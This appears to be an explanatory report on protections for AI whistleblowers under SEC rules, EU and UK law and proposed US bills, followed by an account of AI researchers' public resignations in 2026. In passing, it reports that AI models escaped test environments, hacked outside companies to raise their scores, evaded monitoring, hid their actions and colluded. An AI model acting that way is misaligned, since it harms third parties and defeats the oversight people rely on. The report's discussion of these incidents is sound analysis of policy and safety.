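Several vague warnings together can show a pattern. In the invented example, each letter is one and a half times as likely to appear if there is a hidden hazard as if there isn't. If three researchers independently wrote such letters about the same company, the chance of a hazard would rise from 10% to about 27%. Five letters would raise it to about 46%, and it would take eight to be more convincing than one checkable allegation.

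In practice, the letters would rarely be independent. Researchers at the same company read the same news, discuss the same worries and copy each other's style. If the second letter appeared mainly because the first had attracted attention, it would add little evidence. Investigators would learn more from three people who left different teams in different months and separately mentioned the same product launch.

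A fragment of information can also help an agency that already has some of the facts. The SEC forwards complaints about an existing investigation to the staff working on it, and it can reward information that contributes significantly to the investigation's success. A name or document title that means nothing to the public might help investigators, but only if the writer sends it to the agency or an investigator happens to notice it.

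Vague warnings also harm the company and its staff, who have nothing specific to rebut. Suspicion may fall on people who did nothing wrong, and the company has no obvious way to clear them.

### Being specific without leaking secrets

Most of the reasons for vagueness apply to public statements, so the simplest solution is to send the details privately to somebody who can lawfully receive them. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first, allow time for a repair and publish the technical details later, if at all. An AI researcher who finds a dangerous capability could likewise give the full results to the company's security team or a government agency, and tell the public only that the report exists.

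The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous whistleblower can qualify for an award only if a lawyer files the tip for them. The SEC requires the lawyer to check the whistleblower's identity and keep the signed original of the form. It also asks which documents in the tip could reveal who sent it. Even with these steps, a court may later require the SEC to produce records that identify the whistleblower.

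A lawyer can help an employee before they decide whether to report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity for what they tell a lawyer in confidence about a suspected violation. The lawyer can identify which agency has authority over the problem, which facts the employee can safely give it, and whether the planned public statement would break a contract. The employee should also tell the lawyer about anything they learned from the company's own lawyers, since the SEC asks about this on its form and restrictions may apply.

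Some people won't know whether their concern is serious enough to justify paying for legal advice. Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. They also recommend that the office have enough staff to sort through the tips. Without enough staff, a better-publicised office could receive thousands of reports and miss the important ones.

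The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report. An employee who reports inside the company first can still qualify for an award if the company passes the information to the SEC and the employee also reports to the SEC within 120 days. An employee who resigns before deciding what to do may lose time as well as access to information.

Former employees can also use material that is already public. The SEC rewards independent analysis of public documents if it reveals important signs of a violation that aren't apparent from the documents themselves. A researcher might point out that a company's published safety report omits a test that the company told investors it always runs. Outsiders might not notice the omission themselves, but they could check it without confidential documents.

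Another approach is to name the question that an investigator should ask. The examples below are invented.

| Vague statement | More useful question | Where an investigator could look |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety keeps losing to speed" | Did the company run every test in its published framework before its latest release? | Test logs and the approval for the release |
| "Staff are under pressure" | Has a manager overruled a written objection from the safety team this year? | The objection and the manager's reply |
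| "The models are getting harder to control" | Has a model evaded monitoring outside a test, and did the company tell the state? | Incident records and reports to California's Office of Emergency Services |

Publishing a question can disclose information even if it doesn't reveal the answer. If a former employee publicly tells reporters to ask what happened in the March evaluation, readers learn that something probably happened. The question might also breach a confidentiality agreement, or a non-disparagement agreement if it implies criticism. The former employee could send the exact question to an agency and publish a broader one after a lawyer has read it.

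An exit statement can also be clear about its scope without disclosing anything confidential. The writer can say whether the concern is about one company or the whole industry, whether it relates to a past decision or a prediction, and whether they have already raised it with the board or an authority. Writers who don't know of any violation can say that too, which saves readers from guessing whether the letter hints at one.

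## Europe's rules on going public and the bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

Unlike California's SB 53, European Union law protects employees who take a warning straight to the public if they reveal a breach of the law and meet certain conditions. Members of Congress have proposed the first federal protections written for AI whistleblowers, but these would cover reports to officials and managers, not to the press.

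### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work in certain fields, such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extended this protection to reports of breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but not the start of whistleblower protection.

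The delay still leaves employees with less to report, since a company can't breach a duty that doesn't apply yet. But it matters little at companies that train general-purpose models, whose duties began in August 2025. The makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad enough that an employee who finds a serious danger can often point to a possible breach.

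The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does, including former employees, job applicants, shareholders, self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. Breaches include those that are very likely to happen and conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording.

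If a whistleblower is penalized at work after a protected report or disclosure, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Whistleblowers aren't liable under confidentiality agreements or trade-secret law if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Employers can't use a contract to remove these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

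A directive binds governments rather than private employers, so each country writes its own version into national law. An engineer in Dublin would sue under Irish law and one in Paris under French law. An engineer in San Francisco could report a breach to the European authorities but would generally have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

### When Article 15 protects a public disclosure

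Employees can choose to report inside the company or go directly to an authority. Article 15 of the directive protects them for going public in any of three situations:

1. They have reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, but an authority can take six if it has good reason.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
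3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably not get the breach addressed, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

An employee who has complained only to a manager can't use the first route, however long the manager ignores the complaint.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator in an AI company's Paris office posts on social media: "We plan to release our new model on Monday. In last week's tests it gave working instructions for a nerve agent. Managers deleted that result from the risk report they sent to the AI Office." A colleague resigns and posts: "The company is not ready for what it is building, and everyone should be worried."

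| Test | The evaluator's post | The colleague's post |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reveal a breach of EU law? | Yes, a false report to a regulator and probably a failure to reduce a known risk | No |
| Are there reasonable grounds to believe it? | Yes, if the evaluator saw the test result and both versions of the report | There is no factual claim about a breach to assess |
| Does it fit one of the three situations? | Probably the second, because the release is days away and the harm could be irreversible | No, because all three concern a breach |
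| Was the disclosure necessary to reveal the breach? | Yes, as long as the post leaves out the instructions themselves | No |

The company might argue that the evaluator should have alerted the AI Office, which could have acted before Monday. Article 15 doesn't require this if the danger is imminent. If the release were six months away, the evaluator would be much safer reporting to an authority first and waiting for an answer. AI companies can finish testing a model and release it in less than three months, so reporting first and waiting may be too slow for a warning about a particular release.

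The directive wouldn't protect the colleague's post even if an authority had ignored a detailed report for three months, because it defines a public disclosure as making information about breaches public, which the post doesn't do. The colleague is still free to publish the post, but couldn't use the directive to escape a non-disparagement agreement. The report would still be protected.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

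The European Commission opened the AI Office's whistleblower tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the EU's Whistleblower Directive covered breaches of the AI Act. Until then, the directive protected people who reported such a breach only if the same conduct also broke another law it covered, such as the EU's data protection rules.

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that makes general-purpose models. They can write in any official EU language and track an anonymous report through the tool's inbox. National authorities handle many other breaches of the AI Act, such as an employer's misuse of a high-risk hiring system.

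People who report to an EU body have the same protection as those who report to a national authority, and people who report anonymously keep that protection if the company later identifies them. It is less clear when someone can go public after the AI Office fails to respond, because the deadlines in Article 15 come from the directive's rules for employers and national authorities. A cautious employee could send the same report to a national authority, which would have a definite deadline.

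### Public disclosure in the UK

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the Employment Rights Act 1996 applies instead of the EU directive. It protects workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing information in the public interest about certain kinds of wrongdoing, or about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. To go to the press or the public, they must also reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and act reasonably in the circumstances. Unless the problem is exceptionally serious, they must also meet one of three conditions: they have already told the employer or a regulator much the same thing, they reasonably expect retaliation for doing so, or there is no suitable regulator and they reasonably expect the employer to conceal the evidence. Contracts can't prevent a protected disclosure.

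In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* in 2018 that a disclosure needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to tend to show one of the listed problems. An earlier ruling gave the example of a hospital worker, who conveys information by saying that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks, but not by saying only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules. A farewell post that says a company isn't ready for its own models would probably fail this test.

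### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Congress had already passed separate whistleblower laws for industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains.

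The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for a company's revenue or computing power, and it doesn't matter whether the person's job involves safety. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
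- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or to a colleague who the employee reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. The pretraining engineer in the earlier example could rely on this bill, but probably had no protection under California law for reporting a danger before the company had broken any rule.

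An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't issue a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. Employees who win would get their jobs back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes their legal costs. They would have to prove only that the report contributed to the retaliation, as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

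The bill would let employees sue years after the retaliation, but only if they first complain to the Labor Department. The procedure for those complaints comes from the aviation whistleblower law, which normally gives people only 90 days to file one.

No contract or company policy could take away these rights, and employers couldn't require arbitration before an employee sought help from the department or a court.

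### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. When Congress first adopted it in 1978, a Senate committee report gave two examples. The law would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency wasn't doing enough for the environment.

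The best-known case concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force was too small. She said that accidents had increased on a busy parkway near Washington, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The government fired her. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that judges should consider three things:

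- **Likelihood.** A danger isn't substantial if it could cause harm only in speculative or improbable conditions.
- **Timing.** Harm that is likely soon counts for more than harm in the distant future.
- **Severity.** The worse the possible consequences, the more substantial the danger.

In 2010 the court held that her statement about the parkway was a protected disclosure, and she won her job back in 2011. She had named a place, a cause and a harm that was already happening. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that courts have never required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. They consider the courts' standard better suited to AI's uncertain risks than SB 53's threshold of catastrophic risk.

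They use a recent incident as an example. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If an employee had noticed a weakness in the test environment a week earlier and warned a government agency, the warning would have identified a model, an escape route and a date, so it would have done well on timing. The company could have argued that an escape was improbable or wouldn't have endangered the public.

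A warning that AI systems will escape human control within ten years is much weaker under this test. The harm would be enormous, but it is distant and experts disagree about how likely it is. An employee could strengthen the warning by describing a model that had repeatedly disabled its monitoring during ordinary work, because the danger would then depend less on a forecast.

The hardest cases involve a small chance of an enormous disaster. An employee who believes that a release has a 1% chance of killing a million people expects 10,000 deaths on average. That danger is hard to call trivial, but a judge could still call the conditions improbable. The employee has to prove only that the belief was reasonable, not that the 1% is correct, and test results would support this far better than a personal estimate. No publicly known ruling applies the phrase to an advanced AI model.

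Chambers was protected even though she spoke to a newspaper. The law for federal employees protects speaking to the press unless the information is classified or another law specifically forbids its release. S. 1792 uses that law's standard of danger but omits its protection for speaking to the press.

### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee on health and labour. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. A year later the committee still hadn't acted on it, according to *S. 1792*, from the tracking service Legisletter.

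In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered what Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. This gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with covering contractors as well as employees, but S. 1792 already covered both.

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of it covers subjects other than whistleblowing, including safety audits, research and jobs. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the draft's whistleblower provisions in two sentences.

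| | S. 1792 (the amendment is nearly identical) | Great American AI Act, as its sponsors summarise it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
| What they can report | Security lapses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Violations of federal AI law |
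| Who can receive the report | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act | Not specified |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | The same |
| Arbitration and waivers | Contracts can't remove the rights or require arbitration first | Not specified |

Sayidali and colleagues say the strengths of the three proposals include protecting internal and external reports and banning compulsory arbitration, though they say the Great American AI Act has such strengths only "to an extent".

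The biggest difference is in what employees can report. The Great American AI Act would create new duties for large developers, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, so employees would have more violations to report. But the act's whistleblower section would not protect an evaluator who warned about a danger that the company had handled lawfully.

### What supporters want to change

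Sayidali and colleagues call the proposals an important first step that doesn't yet address all the pressures on AI insiders. The same three researchers and a fourth propose detailed amendments to S. 1792 in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026).

Gitau and colleagues first object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". A federal employee only has to disclose a danger, but an AI employee would also have to show that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost anything it had done, such as holding a meeting, and argue that the employee had no protection. They expect courts to take years to settle what the words mean, and recommend deleting them, which would bring the bill closer to the law it borrows from.

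The bill is also limited to violations of federal law. Most US rules specific to advanced AI models are state laws, so an employee who reported that a company had violated SB 53 by ignoring its published safety framework might have no federal claim.

Like SB 53, the bill leaves out people who work for outside testing organisations, even though they might discover that a company had reported only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues want to cover anyone with written permission to use a company's non-public systems. Congress has fixed a similar gap before, when it extended Sarbanes-Oxley to private subsidiaries of listed companies. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act had failed, many because the employee worked for such a subsidiary.

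Other amendments would make retaliation more expensive and easier to prove:

- **Equity.** Double back pay would explicitly include shares and similar pay. One court recently held that stock options are not wages.
- **Timing.** A court would presume that a punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, as a California law already provides, unless the employer proved otherwise.
- **Fines.** The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. S. 1792 has no fines, only payments to the employee.
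- **Visas.** A foreign employee who was at risk of losing legal status because of retaliation could stay and work for up to two years, with extensions while the case continued.
- **Contracts.** Companies couldn't use agreements that discourage reporting, even if they never enforced them. The model is the SEC rule that OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers relied on in 2024.

Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees who go public after other channels fail, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when a report would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. These conditions closely resemble those in Article 15, but the proposed protection excludes classified information. As Chambers's case shows, such protection would be new in the United States only for private-sector workers, like those at AI companies, though Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented there.

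### Objections to the bills

AI companies have reportedly objected that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets. S. 1792 partly addresses this objection because it doesn't protect anyone who gives secrets to a competitor or a newspaper. But employees could still send technical details to any member of Congress, and the bill has no rules on how the recipient must handle them.

Employers could also object to how many workplaces the bill covers. It applies to nearly any business that pays a worker, and to violations connected with the use of AI as well as its development. A shop assistant who reported that scheduling software was cheating staff out of overtime might qualify for protection. Sponsors could reasonably want to protect that person too, but a bill aimed at the dangers of advanced AI would then produce many ordinary employment disputes. Limiting the danger provision to advanced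 models would partly answer this objection without adopting SB 53's restriction to safety staff.

Most of the published criticism of the Great American AI Act concerns the draft as a whole. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quoted a House Democratic commission on AI as saying that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the task. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's argument that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House.

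### Would federal law override state protections?

S. 1792 has no clause overriding state law, so employees could use it alongside SB 53 or New York's general whistleblower law. The Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically target AI model development for three years after it passed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the act would "federalize", meaning replace with national standards that state attorneys general could help enforce.

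The draft would preserve laws that apply generally, including workplace protections. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably remain in force because they cover employees in every industry. SB 53's whistleblower section probably would not, since it applies only to frontier developers.

Trahan's office says the draft would make the leading state protections national standards. In states that have little protection, it would cover employees who report violations. But a safety evaluator in California now has the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and the sponsors' summary of the draft's whistleblower section includes no equivalent right. The evaluator could end up with less protection than before, while a colleague in New York could still rely on section 740.

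This version of the draft has lost momentum. In July 2026 its sponsors' proposals for audits and transparency reports became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since revised that bill without Obernolte formally joining it. In early December it was one of three major proposals before Congress for regulating advanced AI, along with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

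The defence bill was further along. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, by mid-October the House had passed one version and a Senate committee had approved another. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It is unconfirmed whether the Grassley-Coons amendment survived in it. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

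## The resignations of September and October 2026

In September and October 2026, several more AI researchers resigned with public warnings, and one of them reached a far larger audience than Jan Leike or Mrinank Sharma had. That summer, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused training its models.

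A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Their main request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they didn't demand an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the tools were for slowing down if it ever became necessary.

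*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the first day, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324. Signing was probably less risky than signing the Right to Warn letter had been in 2024, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. OpenAI also said, in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might one day need to pace AI development.

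### Jacob Coxon's posts

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his thread at length. Its main claims are:

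- OpenAI and Anthropic are both behaving irresponsibly by racing to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) that can improve itself.
- Many people at OpenAI haven't fully taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first.
- People who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private.
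- The Hugging Face attack has made it more feasible for US companies to agree to limit their pace. Preventing a global race might still require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

He also urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

Coxon didn't accuse either company of breaking a law or its own safety policy. The attack he cited had been public for seven weeks. In an interview the day after he resigned, he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried that a company under pressure to race would later "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

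Coxon's claim about what executives say in private would probably interest an investigator most. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, pointed out that both would have to disclose their risks to investors. If an executive privately expected a catastrophe and approved a document that played down the danger, an employee could report that to the SEC. Coxon's thread would give the SEC a reason to ask about this, but a report would need to identify the executive, the conversation and the misleading statement.

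Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon failed to explain what the public should do. The criticism is fair regarding ordinary readers, who can't negotiate a pacing agreement or ban anything. Coxon did offer legislators and company executives two proposals, but he didn't explain how anyone would enforce them.

### What Coxon gave up

Economists call an action a costly signal if a sincere person would take it but an insincere one would find it too expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sincere researcher would pay up to $500,000 to warn the public, while someone who just wants attention would pay up to $50,000. If resigning costs $150,000, only the sincere researcher resigns, and the public can tell them apart. But if the attention-seeker expects to make $300,000 from a book, both resign and the public learns nothing about their motives.

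Coxon gave up all his equity by leaving Anthropic after four months. He told Axios that employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested, but he didn't say how much his was worth. By the self-reported pay figures that Ganz and Koch cite, a typical engineer at Anthropic would earn about $120,000 to $160,000 in equity over six months, if it vested evenly. The shares might have been worth much more after a stock market listing, since Nolan reported that the company's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked far more equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

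Critics often suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the power of their technology to raise the value of their shares. Coxon replied that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer about Anthropic, but he had not given up his equity in OpenAI, which could rise in value if his warnings made investors think AI was more powerful. However, he also said that a ban on improving models might be necessary. A ban would probably lower the value of his OpenAI shares, so his advice went against his financial interests.

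Even a large personal sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere. Blake Lemoine lost his job at Google over a belief that nearly every expert rejected. Coxon's sacrifice suggests that he cared a great deal about leaving, but not that his forecast is right.

It also can't explain why the posts spread so quickly, because his announcement already had more than 115 million views by the time Axios reported that he had given up his equity.

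### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as people intend.

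Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Coxon's colleagues are a good source on what people inside the company believe, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the belief is true, because they work with the same models and discuss the same arguments. Hubinger's estimate wasn't unusual. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about people losing control of AI.

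Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was more useful than his 10% estimate of extinction because the admission is easier to check. It is about a particular company and comes from the person responsible for the work, and Anthropic could respond by publishing a plan.

Amrith Ramkumar, the reporter who interviewed Coxon, said in a PBS conversation carried by TPT that Coxon's account would have looked very different if his colleagues had disowned it. In February, Anthropic had distanced itself from some descriptions of Sharma's role, but Coxon's most prominent colleagues publicly supported his central claim within a day.

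### Replies from Anthropic and the sceptics

Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety work could catch up. He proposed giving independent evaluators access to the most advanced systems and having companies and governments work together, eventually at the international level. Anthropic had promised evaluators permanent access to its models, equivalent to its own staff's, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

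Amodei nearly agreed with Coxon about the danger but rejected his conclusion that a responsible person should leave. Amodei had already signed the July letter, so the essay isn't strong evidence that Coxon persuaded him.

The day after Coxon's posts, Anthropic also published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the company had mistakenly connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the open internet. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering material for the testing organisation METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. This work must have begun before Coxon resigned, so the timing alone doesn't show that the assessment was a response to him.

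Some critics thought Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. This could explain why a company would call its products extremely powerful, but it is a less convincing explanation for why Hubinger would say his employer had no plan to control them, shortly before investors were due to value the company.

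In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. In a follow-up, he argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be enough. If he is right, Coxon's worst fear is misplaced, but existing systems still need to be controlled, because the models that hacked real companies weren't superintelligent. AI was also advancing quickly. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

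### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. Coxon's resignation persuaded him to explain his decision sooner and in more detail. Benton (2026) agreed in his 11 September statement, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, that AI companies were on track to impose an unprecedented risk on society. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building, and that Hubinger, his former manager, meant what he had said about extinction.

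His main complaint was that the public can't see what is happening inside the companies. A company could lose control of its systems, he warned, "without the public ever knowing". He wanted companies to:

- publish more about how fast their models are improving, and how close they are to building AI that can improve itself
- follow stricter rules on reporting safety incidents and near misses
- write safety frameworks that meet minimum standards
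- let independent organisations check whether they meet those standards

Legislators could make each of these a legal duty. When Benton wrote, federal bills had proposed a general duty to report AI safety incidents, but none had become law. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to the public. Its definition of an incident is narrow, so a company might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, depending on what the model did to avoid its controls. The near-miss reports Benton requested would address this gap.

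Benton also wanted companies to be able to agree to limit the pace of development. Such an agreement could break antitrust law by restricting competition. He thought even holding progress at its current rate could be an improvement, since the companies wanted to go much faster.

Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at about the same time. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported his warning that AI could cause immense harm within five years. In his September post on X, he wrote that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

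He pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had colluded with each other, broken into companies, hidden what they had done and manipulated people. According to 凤凰网, he worried less about how serious each incident was than about what the incidents implied for the reliability of increasingly independent systems. He said he would study why models become misaligned and whether existing safeguards are good enough, and argued that researchers needed more time.

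Unlike Coxon, both men moved to an organisation that could investigate the problem they described. Leaving an AI company did not necessarily end their access to information, because companies had started to let METR examine their systems. METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned models and found several new vulnerabilities. Such access still depends on the companies' agreement, so outside evaluation can't replace a legal duty to disclose incidents.

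### David Robinson and Sofia Liguori

Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in early October. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he had led the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at the company.

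In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". The company relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a product, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

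Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants. This follows from his argument, since trial and error is a poor way to manage a technology if a single error could be catastrophic. A defender of iterative deployment could answer that some problems appear only when people use a product, and that it is better to find them while models are relatively weak. Nuclear engineers also understand their reactors much better than AI researchers understand their models, so regulators would find it harder to write equivalent rules for AI. But inspectors could borrow some nuclear industry practices, such as keeping staff on site, before anyone solved that problem.

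His essay followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, though TechCrunch didn't report any connection.

Later that month, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, presented her decision as an objection to current military contracts, in contrast with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Readers could evaluate her objection without accepting a forecast about superintelligence, because she wanted Google to stop a specific activity, its work for the military.

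### Comparing the warnings

The table compares six resignations over the dangers of AI. In the last column, "official action" means that an authority used one of its powers, for example by holding a hearing, demanding documents or passing a law.

| Person | What outsiders could check | Known personal cost | Corroboration | Proposed remedy | Official action linked to the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
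| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Whether his team got enough computing power | None made public; he joined a competitor | News reports about the broken promise of computing power | More work on safety, security and monitoring | None known |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Whether two internal papers existed and what they said | None made public | None known for the pressures he described | None | None known |
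| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Whether executives expressed greater fear in private | Unvested equity and a career in the industry | Hubinger, Marks and Benton | Pacing agreements, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | Senators' briefing planned; no new law or investigation known |
| Benton, Anthropic, 2026 | Public incidents and gaps in disclosure | None made public | Published investigations of the incidents | Incident reporting, minimum standards and independent checks | None known |
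| Engels, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Recent incidents involving several kinds of misbehaviour | Turned down offers from two AI companies | Companies' own disclosures of some incidents | More time and a controlled pace | None known |
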